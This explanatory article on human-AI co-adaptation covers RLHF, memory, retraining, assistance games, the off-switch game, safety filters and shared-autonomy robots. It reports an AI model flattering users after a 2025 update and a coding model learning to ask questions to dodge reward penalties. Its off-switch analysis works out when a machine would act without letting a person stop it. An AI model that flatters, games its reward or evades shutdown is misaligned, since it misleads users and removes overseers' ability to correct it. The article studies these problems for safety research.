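# Does AI Safety Belong to the Model or to the Human-AI Pair? Alignment When User and System Adapt to Each Other

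## What does it mean for a user and an AI system to adapt to each other?

Human-AI co-adaptation occurs when a person and an AI system change in response to each other over repeated interactions. The person learns which requests work and which answers need checking. The system takes in the person's earlier messages, carries notes from one conversation to the next and, in some products, is retrained on its users' responses. Together, the person and the system are called a pair, or dyad. Co-adaptation matters for AI safety because developers mostly test a model before any of these changes have happened, and without the person who will use it. A model that passes such a test may behave differently with one user after six months, and that user may by then have stopped checking its work. Researchers therefore disagree over whether safety can belong to the model alone or only to the pair.

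The idea is older than chatbots. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) gathered 77 reports, many of them about robots and physical interfaces, and noted that researchers use the prefix "co-" sometimes for "collaborative" and sometimes for "mutual". Mutual adaptation requires both sides to change, so a person who learns the quirks of a fixed tool is not co-adapting with it, and neither is a system that adjusts to a person who stays the same. Few studies observe change on both sides. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) found seven among the 50 works it reviewed.

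### Alignment in one direction

Most AI developers use "alignment" to mean fitting a system to people's goals. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) calls this a "static, unidirectional" view and shows that even its adherents differ on what the system should fit: a user's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences that behaviour reveals, the preferences an informed user would have, the user's interests, or moral values. The choice matters more the longer someone uses a system. A user who accepts every suggestion reveals a preference for accepting, but the suggestions may have created the habit. The review lists this tendency of preferences to adapt as one reason revealed preferences are a poor guide to what people really want.

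The usual method of fitting is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which means training on human ratings. A company takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. The model then writes answers to many prompts, and people rate them or pick the better of two. Because people cannot rate millions of answers, the company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. The reward model supplies a reward function, a rule that scores each answer, and the company adjusts the first model until high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this last stage for ChatGPT, in which OpenAI weighs several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer.

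Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, identify three assumptions in this method: it treats preferences as static regardless of earlier interactions between user and system, it scores one answer at a time, and it scores the model's output rather than what person and model achieve together. Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, similarly object that such training treats human cognition as fixed. The simplification is useful, though, because a rater can often judge an answer within minutes, while it is impractical to wait half a year to learn what habits the answer encouraged. Chen and colleagues themselves credit the method with real improvements in individual outputs.

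### How the system changes

An assistant can adapt within a conversation, across conversations, and over the life of the product. Within a conversation, it adapts through context, which is the text the model processes before producing each reply. If a user complains about long answers, the complaint stays in that text and the next answers tend to be shorter. The model itself doesn't change, and the effect ends with the conversation.

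Memory lets adaptation persist across sessions. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the documentation of the coding assistant Claude Code, explains that every session begins with a fresh context and that two kinds of text carry information over from earlier sessions. The user can write a file of standing instructions, and the assistant saves notes from the user's corrections and preferences. Up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes load at the start of every session, so a remark from March can affect work in May. Both kinds of text guide the model but don't guarantee what it does, so a user who wants to rule out an action needs a separate mechanism that blocks it even if the model attempts it.

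Retraining on users' feedback changes the model itself, and it can now happen within hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, the maker of a code editor, releases a version of its coding model, turns users' responses into reward signals, adjusts the model, tests it and releases it again, as often as every five hours. For its code-completion model, Cursor says that releasing a version and collecting the next data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The results can surprise both the company and its users. At one point the coding model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward function never penalised it for code it had not written. Users could easily have taken these questions for conscientiousness. The team noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

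Retraining also differs from context and memory in whom the system adapts to. Saved notes come from one person or project, but reward signals come from all users, so a pair can change because of what thousands of strangers did. Pooled feedback may also push every pair the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of its GPT-4o model whose training had included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward signal. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or validate users whatever the merits. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. It suspected that several changes had acted together, and thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also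 seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory does so broadly.

### How the user changes

Users usually adapt first by changing their mental model, which is their working idea of what the system does well, where it fails and how it reacts. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) summarises research that divides mental models into three parts, covering the system's general behaviour, its knowledge of various topics and its behaviour in a single output. People can revise these models quickly. In the experiment reported in *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw only an AI system's stated confidence before receiving feedback, and within 50 trials they became much better at judging how reliable a given level of confidence was.

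Reliance is how far a user acts on the system's output without checking it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes the standard aim in automation research as appropriate reliance, which tracks what the system can actually do in the conditions at hand. Users over-rely on a system when they use it where it fails, and under-rely on it when they don't use it where it would help. Trust is an attitude rather than a behaviour, and greater trust need not mean less checking. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) followed 71 computer science students who used the assistant GitHub Copilot to add a feature to a large program. The students' trust rose on average over the ten-day project, but afterwards they still stressed that Copilot needs a competent programmer to verify or correct its output.

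Whether reliance moves in the right direction seems to depend on feedback. Participants in *Learning to Trust* received feedback on every trial. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who never learned the true answers did not adjust significantly to the models' ability. Everyday users probably get feedback some of the time. A programmer sees at once that code fails to run but may not discover a security hole for months, and someone who asks for advice about a friendship may never find out whether it was good.

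Users also change how they phrase requests. Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025 for *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*. One respondent had found that a plain request to track the width of a screen component failed, but naming the programming technique to use worked. Users' skills change too, and not always for the better. Some respondents picked up unfamiliar programming languages faster, but one complained of getting a working solution without understanding why it works.

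Changes in beliefs and preferences are the hardest to observe, since the user may not notice them. In Chen and colleagues' opening example, the developer first wants speed but prefers explanations after a few wrong outputs. This is preference drift, a change over time in what a user wants or approves of. It complicates one-way alignment because the system has to match preferences that change, sometimes in response to the system itself.

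### One pair over six months

That developer relies on the assistant less after it makes errors, and more again as it proves reliable. The following example shows what might happen if the assistant also had memory and were retrained.

In the first month, the developer accepts suggestions quickly. Then the assistant writes code that calls a function a library no longer includes, and fixing the error takes a weekend. Because of this, the developer now reads every line and wants an explanation before each edit.

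In the second month, this caution changes the assistant. The developer keeps telling it to explain first, use the current library, and leave the payment code alone, until the software saves these corrections as notes that it loads at the start of every session. The assistant then makes fewer mistakes in this project and gives explanations without being asked.

Because the assistant has improved, by the fourth month the developer reads its explanation and only skims the code. Under a deadline, the developer tells the assistant to skip the slow tests, meaning only for that week. The software saves this instruction too, so the following week's sessions also skip the tests. Nothing visibly fails, and the developer accepts the results. If the vendor trains on accepted edits, each acceptance also counts as approval when it trains the next version of the model. In the sixth month, a fault that the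 slow tests would have caught reaches customers.

Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, describe the same mechanism in a travel-booking agent. A user agrees once to use a different airport because it saves 100 dollars. The agent stores this trade-off and proposes it again, and the user accepts for convenience. The exception has become a default, although nobody chose to make it one.

Inspecting the model and the developer separately could easily miss the problem. In a fresh session without notes, the model runs the tests, and in the second month the developer would have noticed if it hadn't. The failure required both the saved instruction and the developer's lapsed habit of checking, and each resulted from the other party's earlier behaviour. Not all real users become less careful. One of Vella and Blincoe's respondents recalled being far more cautious six months before, but another now spent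 more time asking whether code was correct, maintainable and secure. These are self-reports. The tools also changed over those six months, so some of the lost caution may have been reasonable.

### The proposal for bidirectional alignment

The best-known attempt to include the human side in the concept of alignment comes from Shen and colleagues. Thirteen researchers selected 411 papers in machine learning, language processing and human-computer interaction from more than 34,000 published between January 2019 and January 2024, then coded them. They concluded that this literature largely overlooks long-term change and the importance of interaction, and proposed a two-part framework called "bidirectional human-AI alignment".

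One half of this mutual adaptation is the familiar task of fitting AI to people: deciding which values matter, how people can specify them, and how developers build them into a system through data, training, customisation and evaluation. The other half is helping people adjust to AI, which includes how they learn to understand, explain and criticise it, and how individuals and societies change their behaviour in response. The label for this second half, "aligning humans to AI", covers courses in AI literacy, explanations that help users catch errors, and audits of deployed systems. This work doesn't imply that people ought to conform to machines, though the label could suggest it. *Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), which brought the argument to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, names long-term interaction design and mutual understanding among the significant gaps in current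 research.

People can work on adapting the model to its users and the users to the model without treating the pair as the object of alignment. A company can train its model on ratings while a university teaches students to question the model's answers. Each tests its own work, but neither tests how the students and the model work together. The two efforts can even undermine each other. For example, if users have learned to discount an overconfident assistant's claims and the company then corrects the overconfidence, the users will for a while discount advice they should take. This happens even though the model has improved by any test of the model alone and the users' skill was real.

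Long and Chilton treat human adaptation "not as alignment in itself", and ask whether the user's expectations and reliance match the system's capabilities. Someone who comes to rely on a memory that the system lacks has adapted but is worse off. Li and Song focus more on the pair, with a method in which human and AI adapt together under a limit on how much can change. In a collaborative navigation task, it succeeded 85.5 percent of the time, against 70.3 percent for the baseline. The meaning of "bidirectional" has also shifted towards the pair. The workshop *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (2025) uses the word for reciprocal co-adaptation, not just for two parallel efforts.

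### Three meanings of "belong"

The question of whether safety belongs to the model or to the pair contains at least three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

First, co-adaptation affects what a tester must measure. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues for measuring joint reliability, because a workflow fails only when the person and the AI miss the same hazard. If a researcher spots 80 percent of hazards, an assistant spots 70 percent, and their misses are independent, together they overlook only 6 percent. Co-adaptation can reduce that independence. A researcher who, after months of good results, looks only where the assistant points will overlook at least 30 percent, compared with 20 percent when working alone. Separate tests of the assistant and the unaided researcher would not show this decline, because they would still give 70 and 80 percent.

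The second is what causes the outcome. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) recounts that cognitive systems engineering, an older field that studies a person and an automated aid as one "joint cognitive system", treats human error as a symptom of that system's design. On this view, the developer failed to check partly because of how the assistant saved an instruction and kept applying it. Even when both contribute to a failure, changing only one of them can be enough to prevent it. In this case, an expiry date on saved instructions might have worked without any change in the developer.

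The third is who answers for the harm. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation meeting, says designers must expect users to make mistakes and game the system, and must ensure that it causes no harm regardless. It assigns designers this duty even though it lists how to measure safety under co-adaptation as an open question. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI wrote that interpreting user feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility", although the users' own ratings had probably helped to cause the problem. The engineers in Vella and Blincoe's surveys held themselves responsible for the code they accepted. A pair cannot pay damages or recall a product, so a person or a company must answer for the harm even where the pair is the right thing to measure.

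## Can alignment be defined for a pair instead of a model?

Measuring a human-AI pair requires a definition of success that covers both the person and the system. Several research groups have proposed definitions in which the person acts, learns and makes mistakes instead of only rating answers. Each definition relies on assumptions about how people behave, and much of the dispute over where safety belongs is about whether those assumptions still hold after people have used the system for a while.

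### Scoring an answer or scoring an interaction

Most alignment methods adjust a policy, which is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation. A chatbot's policy, written π, gives the probability of each possible output y after a prompt x. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, the standard objective is to choose the π that maximises

E[ r̂(x, y) ]

Here r̂ is the reward model from the previous section, and the hat marks its scores as estimates. E is the expected value, the average over prompts from a dataset and the policy's outputs for them. The formula includes the person only through the ratings used to train r̂. An answer gets the same score whether the user would check it or act on it immediately.

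Chen and colleagues propose to score a trajectory instead, meaning the whole sequence of situations, human actions and system actions in an interaction. In slightly simplified notation, the aim is now to choose the π that maximises

E[ Σ r(xₜ, aₜ, bₜ; hₜ) ]

The letter t numbers the steps of the interaction, and Σ adds up their rewards. At step t, xₜ is the context both parties can observe, aₜ is the person's action, bₜ is the system's action, and hₜ is the history before that step. In programming, aₜ might be writing a prompt or checking code, and bₜ might be producing code or marking it as uncertain. The average now runs over whole trajectories, which depend on the person's responses as well as on π. Chen and colleagues also allow for hidden factors, such as goals, expertise and mental models, that influence what each party does.

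The two objectives can favour different behaviour. Suppose an assistant can either write code immediately, which users rate 8, or ask a clarifying question first, which they rate 6. The developer checks less after the immediate answer, so the next step is worth 3, compared with 7 after the question. The standard objective favours the immediate answer, 8 to 6, but the trajectory objective also counts the next step and so favours the question, 13 to 11.

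The second formula scores the pair, but the designer still chooses only π. The formula also doesn't specify who decides what counts as a good outcome. For programming, Chen and colleagues suggest correct, maintainable code and appropriate human oversight. They acknowledge that a system rewarded for such outcomes might achieve them by influencing users' beliefs or trust in ways the users never endorsed. Training methods that use such objectives, discussed in a later section, have to deal with this problem.

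Chen and colleagues also define complementarity, the case in which a pair does better than either the person or the system alone:

r(x, a, b; h) > max{ r(x, a, ∅; h), r(x, ∅, b; h) }

The symbol ∅ means one party does nothing, and "max" picks the larger of the two solo results. A pair that scores 78 when the person alone would score 80 and the system alone 70 therefore lacks complementarity. But the same history h appears on both sides of the inequality, and history can change what the person can do alone. If after a year the person alone scores only 60 and the pair scores 75, the pair passes the test even though its score has fallen. To rule this out, a tester must also compare the pair with the person's earlier unaided performance.

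### A goal that only the person knows

The trajectory objective contains a reward r but doesn't specify how the system could learn what it is. An assistance game includes the system's uncertainty about the reward in its definition. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward. That reward depends on a quantity θ, which represents what the human wants. The human observes θ at the start, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. Because the players share one reward, the robot gains nothing by pursuing a different goal, and the human has a reason to teach the robot. The solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together produce the highest expected reward.

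In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples. Working alone, this person would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore does better by making one of each, which gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. In the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, and the robot infers from that choice that θ is in that range.

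If a different user with the same θ simply makes the two preferred items, the total falls from 51 to about 46.9, even though the robot is unchanged. Its policy is the best available only when the user teaches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a robot learning to navigate a grid, using 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. The robot performed better when simulated people chose instructive demonstrations than when they demonstrated the most rewarding route.

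Calculating the best pair of policies assumes that someone can program both players, which the paper calls "clearly infeasible in reality". In practice, people and machines have to arrive at matching policies separately. The definition also holds θ fixed, so it excludes preference drift, and a system that changes what its user wants needs separate treatment.

A robot that misjudges why people act can leave them with no way to correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) demonstrates this with a block-building task that has two possible target shapes. At one stage, the shape the person wants requires the next block at the side, while the other shape allows it at the side or on top. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.25 for the correct shape and assumes that the person acts as if working alone, seeing a block at the side raises its estimate only to 0.4,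 because that move is certain under the correct shape and has a one-in-two chance under the other. The estimate is still below one half, so the robot completes the wrong shape. A block on top would be even stronger evidence for the wrong shape. Whenever the starting probability is below one third, no move by the person prevents the mistake.

Lazarski and Fisac's remedy is a robot that treats the person's move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted the other shape could have shown it by placing the block on top, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean the first shape. For the class of tasks they analyse, this makes the robot corrigible, meaning the person can correct it whatever its initial estimate. But someone who wants the other shape and places a block at the side without thinking would now mislead the robot. Earlier researchers had raised this sensitivity to assumptions about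 the user. Lazarski and Fisac reply that such a robot still responds more to what people do, which gives them more control over the result.

A more basic objection is that there may be no θ to discover. *The Specification Trap* (2025) credits assistance games with handling uncertainty better than other approaches, but points out that being unsure which utility function a person has differs from being unsure whether the person has one. Someone who values both career and family may have no fixed rate for trading one against the other. If so, every candidate the machine considers is wrong. The objection matters little for a block tower, where the person has a shape in mind. It matters more for an assistant that advises someone about work and relationships for years.

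### When should a machine let a person stop it?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) uses a small assistance game to study whether a machine has a reason to accept human control. The machine can take an action immediately, bypassing the person, wait for the person to approve or stop the action, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The person knows whether the action would be good, but the machine can only assign a probability to that.

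Suppose that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the person never errs, waiting is worth 6, because the person approves every good action and stops every bad one. Now let the person make the wrong choice with probability e. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

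0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

When e is 0.1, waiting is worth 5, so the machine does better to defer. When e is 0.5, waiting is worth 1, so the machine does better to act alone. The two options are equal at 0.4. The same machine, with the same aim of serving the person, therefore defers only to people who err less than 40 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch would make the journey more dangerous.

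A single error rate is a simplification. The original paper mostly considers people who make fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that any kind of irrationality in a choice between two options amounts to some probability of picking the worse one, and it lets this probability differ between good and bad actions.

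Adaptation can change both the user's error rate, e, and the probability that the machine's action is bad. When the stakes are plus or minus 10 and the action is more likely good than bad, the machine should defer whenever e is lower than that probability. A machine that is initially 60 percent sure its action is good would defer to a user who errs 20 percent of the time, because waiting is worth 4 and acting is worth 2. Suppose that after months with this user, the machine is 90 percent sure of its actions. Acting is then worth 8 and waiting 9 − 10e, so the threshold for e drops from 0.4 to 0.1. The machine would now act alone, because waiting is worth only 7 if the user's error rate is unchanged. If the user has also become less attentive, e has risen and the case for deferring is weaker still.

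This is no loss to the user if the machine's 90 percent is accurate. If the true figure is still 60 percent, acting alone yields 2 where deferring would have yielded 4, and the user has lost the chance to intervene. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident machine is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. The later paper *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds that with an imperfectly rational person, the machine leaves its switch enabled only under uncertainty. It leaves repeated interaction, where co-adaptation would occur, to future work.

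An assistant may not always defer to a user, even a perfectly rational one, if each has information the other lacks. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a user wants to delete files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code suits. Old code on the new version fails harmlessly, with a payoff of -1, but new code on the old version crashes the computer, with a payoff of -5. If the assistant always asks first, the best average payoff is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. How much a machine should defer thus depends on how knowledge is divided within the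 pair.

### Keeping a pair away from disaster

All of these definitions call for maximising an expected total, so a large enough benefit can outweigh a serious harm. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, reject that trade-off for critical needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin. They borrow from control theory, the mathematics engineers use to keep aircraft and other machines within safe limits, and define safety as meeting those needs at all times.

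Their model describes the interaction with a joint state made up of the condition of the world, the AI system's internal state, and the person's internal state, including beliefs and intentions. All three change at each step. The person's next internal state depends on what the system has just done, so the equations include co-adaptation. The failure set consists of the joint states in which the person has already suffered a critical harm.

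Avoiding the failure set takes foresight. A car accelerating towards stopped traffic hasn't crashed yet, but it may soon be unable to brake in time. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore look for the safe set, meaning every state from which the system can still avoid failure, whatever the person does within an allowed range. In their conversational example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Telling the child to put the food in a bowl and microwave it causes no immediate harm, but the child may pick a metal bowl. Specifying a microwave-safe bowl keeps the conversation within the safe set.

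Bajcsy and Fisac propose a filter that sits between an AI model and its user. A monitor predicts whether failure would still be avoidable after each output the model proposes. If so, the output goes through; otherwise the filter replaces it, for example with the output of a fallback policy designed only to avoid failure. They prove that, whatever the model proposes, the pair never enters the failure set as the system assesses it, provided the interaction starts in a state that the monitor correctly judges safe and the person's actions stay within the allowed range. The guarantee depends on the system's assessment because the system can't observe the person's mind. A chatbot may have no sign that a remark has distressed someone, in which case its filter can't react to the harm.

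The guarantee depends on the allowed range of human actions. In aviation, engineers can base this range on the physical limits of an aircraft's thrust and angle, but nobody has comparable limits for conversation. If the range includes a child who ignores the word "microwave-safe", the chatbot may have to refuse to help with microwaves at all, but if the range excludes that child, the theorem doesn't apply to such a child. The developer from the previous section poses the same problem. A coding assistant designed for people who read every line has no guarantee with a developer who only skims by the fourth month, while one designed for people who read nothing would have to run the slow tests every time, even if the developer asked it to stop.

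Bajcsy and Fisac let the allowed range vary with the system's current model of the user, so it could widen as a developer becomes less careful, provided the system notices the change. They expect language models could help by simulating many plausible human responses, but concede that learned components will probably support only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) later trained versions of the filter for language-model agents in simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance. They detected danger more reliably than existing guardrails that classify text, without reducing task performance, and the same filter worked with different underlying models. However, its safety calculation simplifies the person. In the driver-assistance setting, the human driver is part of the process that turns the system's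 advice into a steering command, and the equation no longer contains a separate opponent who chooses the worst allowed human behaviour. The experiments support looking ahead to consequences, but they don't test whether a filter stays reliable as a real driver changes over months.

### One assistant, different users

An invented example shows how much the harm from an assistant can depend on its users. Assistant A is almost flawless on routine questions but often wrong on unusual ones, and it doesn't warn users when a question is unusual. Careful users take unusual questions to a specialist, while trusting users ask A about everything. Assistant B makes more mistakes on routine questions but warns users when a question is unusual. The first two columns of figures give the harms per 100 decisions for each kind of user, and the last two give the average for two mixes of users.

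| | Careful users | Trusting users | 20% of users trusting | 60% of users trusting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Assistant A | 1 | 9 | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Assistant B | 4 | 5 | 4.2 | 4.6 |

A is safer in the first mix and B in the second. The ranking switches when three users in seven, or about 43 percent, are trusting. A would score much better than B on a benchmark that used only careful expert testers.

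The assistant may also change the mix of users. A's good record on routine questions gives careful users a reason to stop consulting specialists. Suppose 20 percent of users are trusting at first, and a tenth of A's remaining careful users become trusting each month. After three months, nearly 42 percent of A's users are trusting, and A causes about 4.3 harms per 100 decisions. If B's visible mistakes keep its users as careful as they were, B still causes 4.2. A was much safer than B at first but is now slightly less safe, even though its code hasn't changed.

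### Safety defined over every user

Someone who thinks safety belongs to the model can accept this whole example. A glass is fragile because it would break if something hit it, but fragility is a property of the glass alone. Similarly, it is a fact about A that it causes 1 harm with careful users and 9 with trusting ones. On this view, researchers need only define a model's safety over all the users it may have. The approach also has practical advantages. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the view that tests of fixed outputs are indispensable because they are scalable and reproducible.

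The existing debate over whether safety is a model property doesn't settle this question, because it has mostly concerned misuse. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model asked to write an email can't tell whether the link in it will lead to a fraudulent page. They exclude overreliance on flawed advice from their argument and say that it makes sense to study models to understand that problem. A reply, *ai safety is sometimes a model property*, holds that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or context. This claim concerns where to intervene and fits either view of the two assistants. For example, adding warnings to A might prevent many harms even though the number of harms depends on the users.

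"All the users it may meet" still needs to be interpreted. An average requires a weight for each kind of user, and the table shows that changing the weights can reverse the result. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that traditional safety engineers avoid this difficulty by assessing a system in a specified context, such as a self-driving car on certain roads at certain speeds. Work on general-purpose models typically considers factors beyond any particular application, so it has no natural set of weights.

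Judging each model by its worst users avoids the need for weights but can give bad advice. B is better by that standard because its worst users produce 5 harms rather than 9, but a hospital whose staff are all careful would suffer 4 harms with B instead of 1. In the off-switch game, if the users include someone who always chooses wrongly, deferring to that person is worth −4 and acting alone is worth 2. A machine designed for its worst user would therefore never let anyone switch it off, so even an adult could not stop the toddler's car.

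A machine that can tell its users apart does better. Suppose that half of them err 10 percent of the time and half 70 percent. Deferring to everyone yields 5 with the first group and −1 with the second, an average of 2, which is no better than acting alone. Deferring only to the first group yields an average of 3.5. But this requires personalization, which means adjusting the system's behaviour to each user. The machine must estimate each person's error rate from past behaviour, and that rate may change within months.

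The range of users also has to include people the model has changed. If A's assessors sample only the people who use it on the first day, they miss the harm that later results from its good record. A defender of model-level safety can answer by adding a rule for how users respond and evaluating the model over all the trajectories that would follow from a given starting population. This definition is coherent, and it has much the same ingredients as Chen and colleagues' objective and Bajcsy and Fisac's safe set, since it evaluates a system's policy against human behaviour that changes over time. Two researchers could accept it, agree on every figure, and still disagree about whether to call the result a property of the model or of the pair.

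The definition is harder to apply in practice. Testing the model alone cannot show how quickly careful users become trusting. Someone who learned to trust a different assistant may also bring that habit to A. And if A has a memory or its maker retrains it, the definition must cover the rules by which A changes, since the version assessors tested may no longer be in use.

A developer could still publish the claim that A causes fewer than 4.2 harms per 100 decisions as long as fewer than 40 percent of its users are trusting. That would be a true statement about a model, and it would be useful to a buyer who tracks how people use it. At the rate of change assumed above, the condition would fail during the third month.

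## What happens when a robot and its user each try to change the other's plan?

Robots make mutual adaptation easy to observe, because when a person and a robot arm's software aim for different bottles, the arm can't reach for both. Much of the research concerns shared autonomy, in which a machine combines a person's input with its own planning. For example, someone with little arm movement might steer a robot arm with a joystick while software turns the robot's hand to the right angle for a grasp. Without that help, steering is slow and sometimes impossible, because the arm can move in more directions than a joystick can control at once.

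### When the user's goal is fixed

Engineers have often treated shared autonomy as a problem of working out which goal the user has. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) describes a system that starts with a list of possible goals, such as a canteen, a block and a cup on a table. After each joystick movement, it calculates how probable each goal is, then moves the arm in the direction that most reduces the expected remaining effort across all of them. If two objects lie straight ahead, the arm can move forward before the system has identified which one the user wants.

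Ten people with experience in robotics tried this system and a simpler one, which predicts a single goal and helps more as its confidence rises. With this system, which helped from the start, they picked up objects faster and moved the joystick less. But they felt less in control, and one user disliked feeling that the arm had a mind of its own. They leaned towards the simpler system, though the difference was not statistically significant. Some users changed their strategy and let the arm move mostly by itself, only nudging it towards the right object, while others often steered against it.

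Javdani and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes users don't adapt to the help they get. They calculated the probability that the user wanted each object from the user's inputs alone. If they had also counted the arm's own motion as evidence, a wrong guess would have moved the arm towards the wrong object and so made the guess look better. But the same problem returns when a user follows the arm's lead, because the joystick movements then partly reflect where the arm was already going.

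The model also assumes that the user has chosen the right goal. But a user may choose an unstable grip or stack a heavy item on a fragile one, and a robot that always follows its user will then help cause the resulting accident.

### A model in which either side can give way

Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, dropped both assumptions. A lot of later work on robots that plan for a user's adaptation builds on this paper, which extends a 2016 conference paper. In its main example, a person and a robot called HERB carry a table out of a room. The job goes better if HERB faces the door, because its sensor points forward. The person doesn't know this and may prefer to turn the table the other way.

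At each step, the person follows one plan and sees which plan the robot seems to follow. The person then switches to the robot's plan with probability α, which the paper calls the person's adaptability. Someone with an α of 0 never switches, and someone with an α of 1 switches at the first disagreement. The robot isn't given α in advance, so it has to estimate it during the task and decide whether to keep its own plan or adopt the person's.

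The model also limits the person's memory. People rarely have time to reason through everything that has happened, so in the model they respond only to the last k steps, where k is small. This limit gives the bounded-memory adaptation model its name. The researchers preferred the model to standard game theory, which often assumes more rational players.

In a pilot study with 30 people, Nikolaidis and colleagues set k to 1, so the robot remembered only one step. In 23 percent of the samples, the person switched to the robot's plan just as the robot switched to the person's, and then the person switched back. Because the robot had just followed the person's original plan, it counted this return as a second concession and wrongly classed a stubborn person as adaptable. With k set to 3, the robot could detect that the person had gone back to the original plan.

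### Estimating whether a user will switch

The robot begins by treating five values of the user's adaptability, α, as equally likely: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Suppose the robot moves clearly towards its own goal and the user clearly refuses to switch. A user with adaptability α refuses with probability 1 − α, so the robot multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α. The products are 0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05 and 0, which add up to 0.5. The robot divides each product by 0.5 to get the new probabilities, and repeats the calculation from there if the user refuses again.

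| Possible α | At the start | After one refusal | After two refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected α** | **0.50** | **0.25** | **0.17** |

The bottom row is the average of the five values, weighted by their probabilities. After two refusals, complete stubbornness is by far the most likely explanation. If the user had switched at the first disagreement, expected α would have risen to 0.75.

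Real joystick movements are seldom so clear. When the arm moves straight ahead, it could be heading for either of two bottles, and a user who keeps steering left may not have noticed a disagreement. If the arm seems equally likely to be heading for either bottle, the user keeps to the left plan with probability 1 − α/2, and expected α falls only to about 0.42. The robot also has to infer the user's goal from shaky inputs, so in shared autonomy it estimates the goal and α together.

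### What a disagreement costs

When a person and a robot carry a table together, the person can stop it from turning, because it turns only if both push the same way. A person directing a robot arm with a joystick can't block its movements like this, because the robot's software moves the arm and can override the joystick. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, point out that software built only to maximise performance would always move toward its own goal, whatever the user did. They therefore penalise each step at which the robot seems to follow a different plan from the user's.

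In the experiment, the reward is 11 for the robot's preferred bottle and 10 for the other, and each step of open disagreement subtracts 0.32. Ignoring the small discount that the model applies to later rewards, three steps of disagreement subtract 0.96, almost all of the 1 gained by reaching the preferred bottle. Four steps subtract 1.28, which is more than the gain.

Whether the robot should hold out depends on the user's α. On a long approach, a user with an α of 0.5 takes two steps on average to switch, for a loss of 0.64, so the robot does better to hold out. A user with an α of 0.25 takes four steps on average, for a loss of 1.28, so the robot does better to give way.

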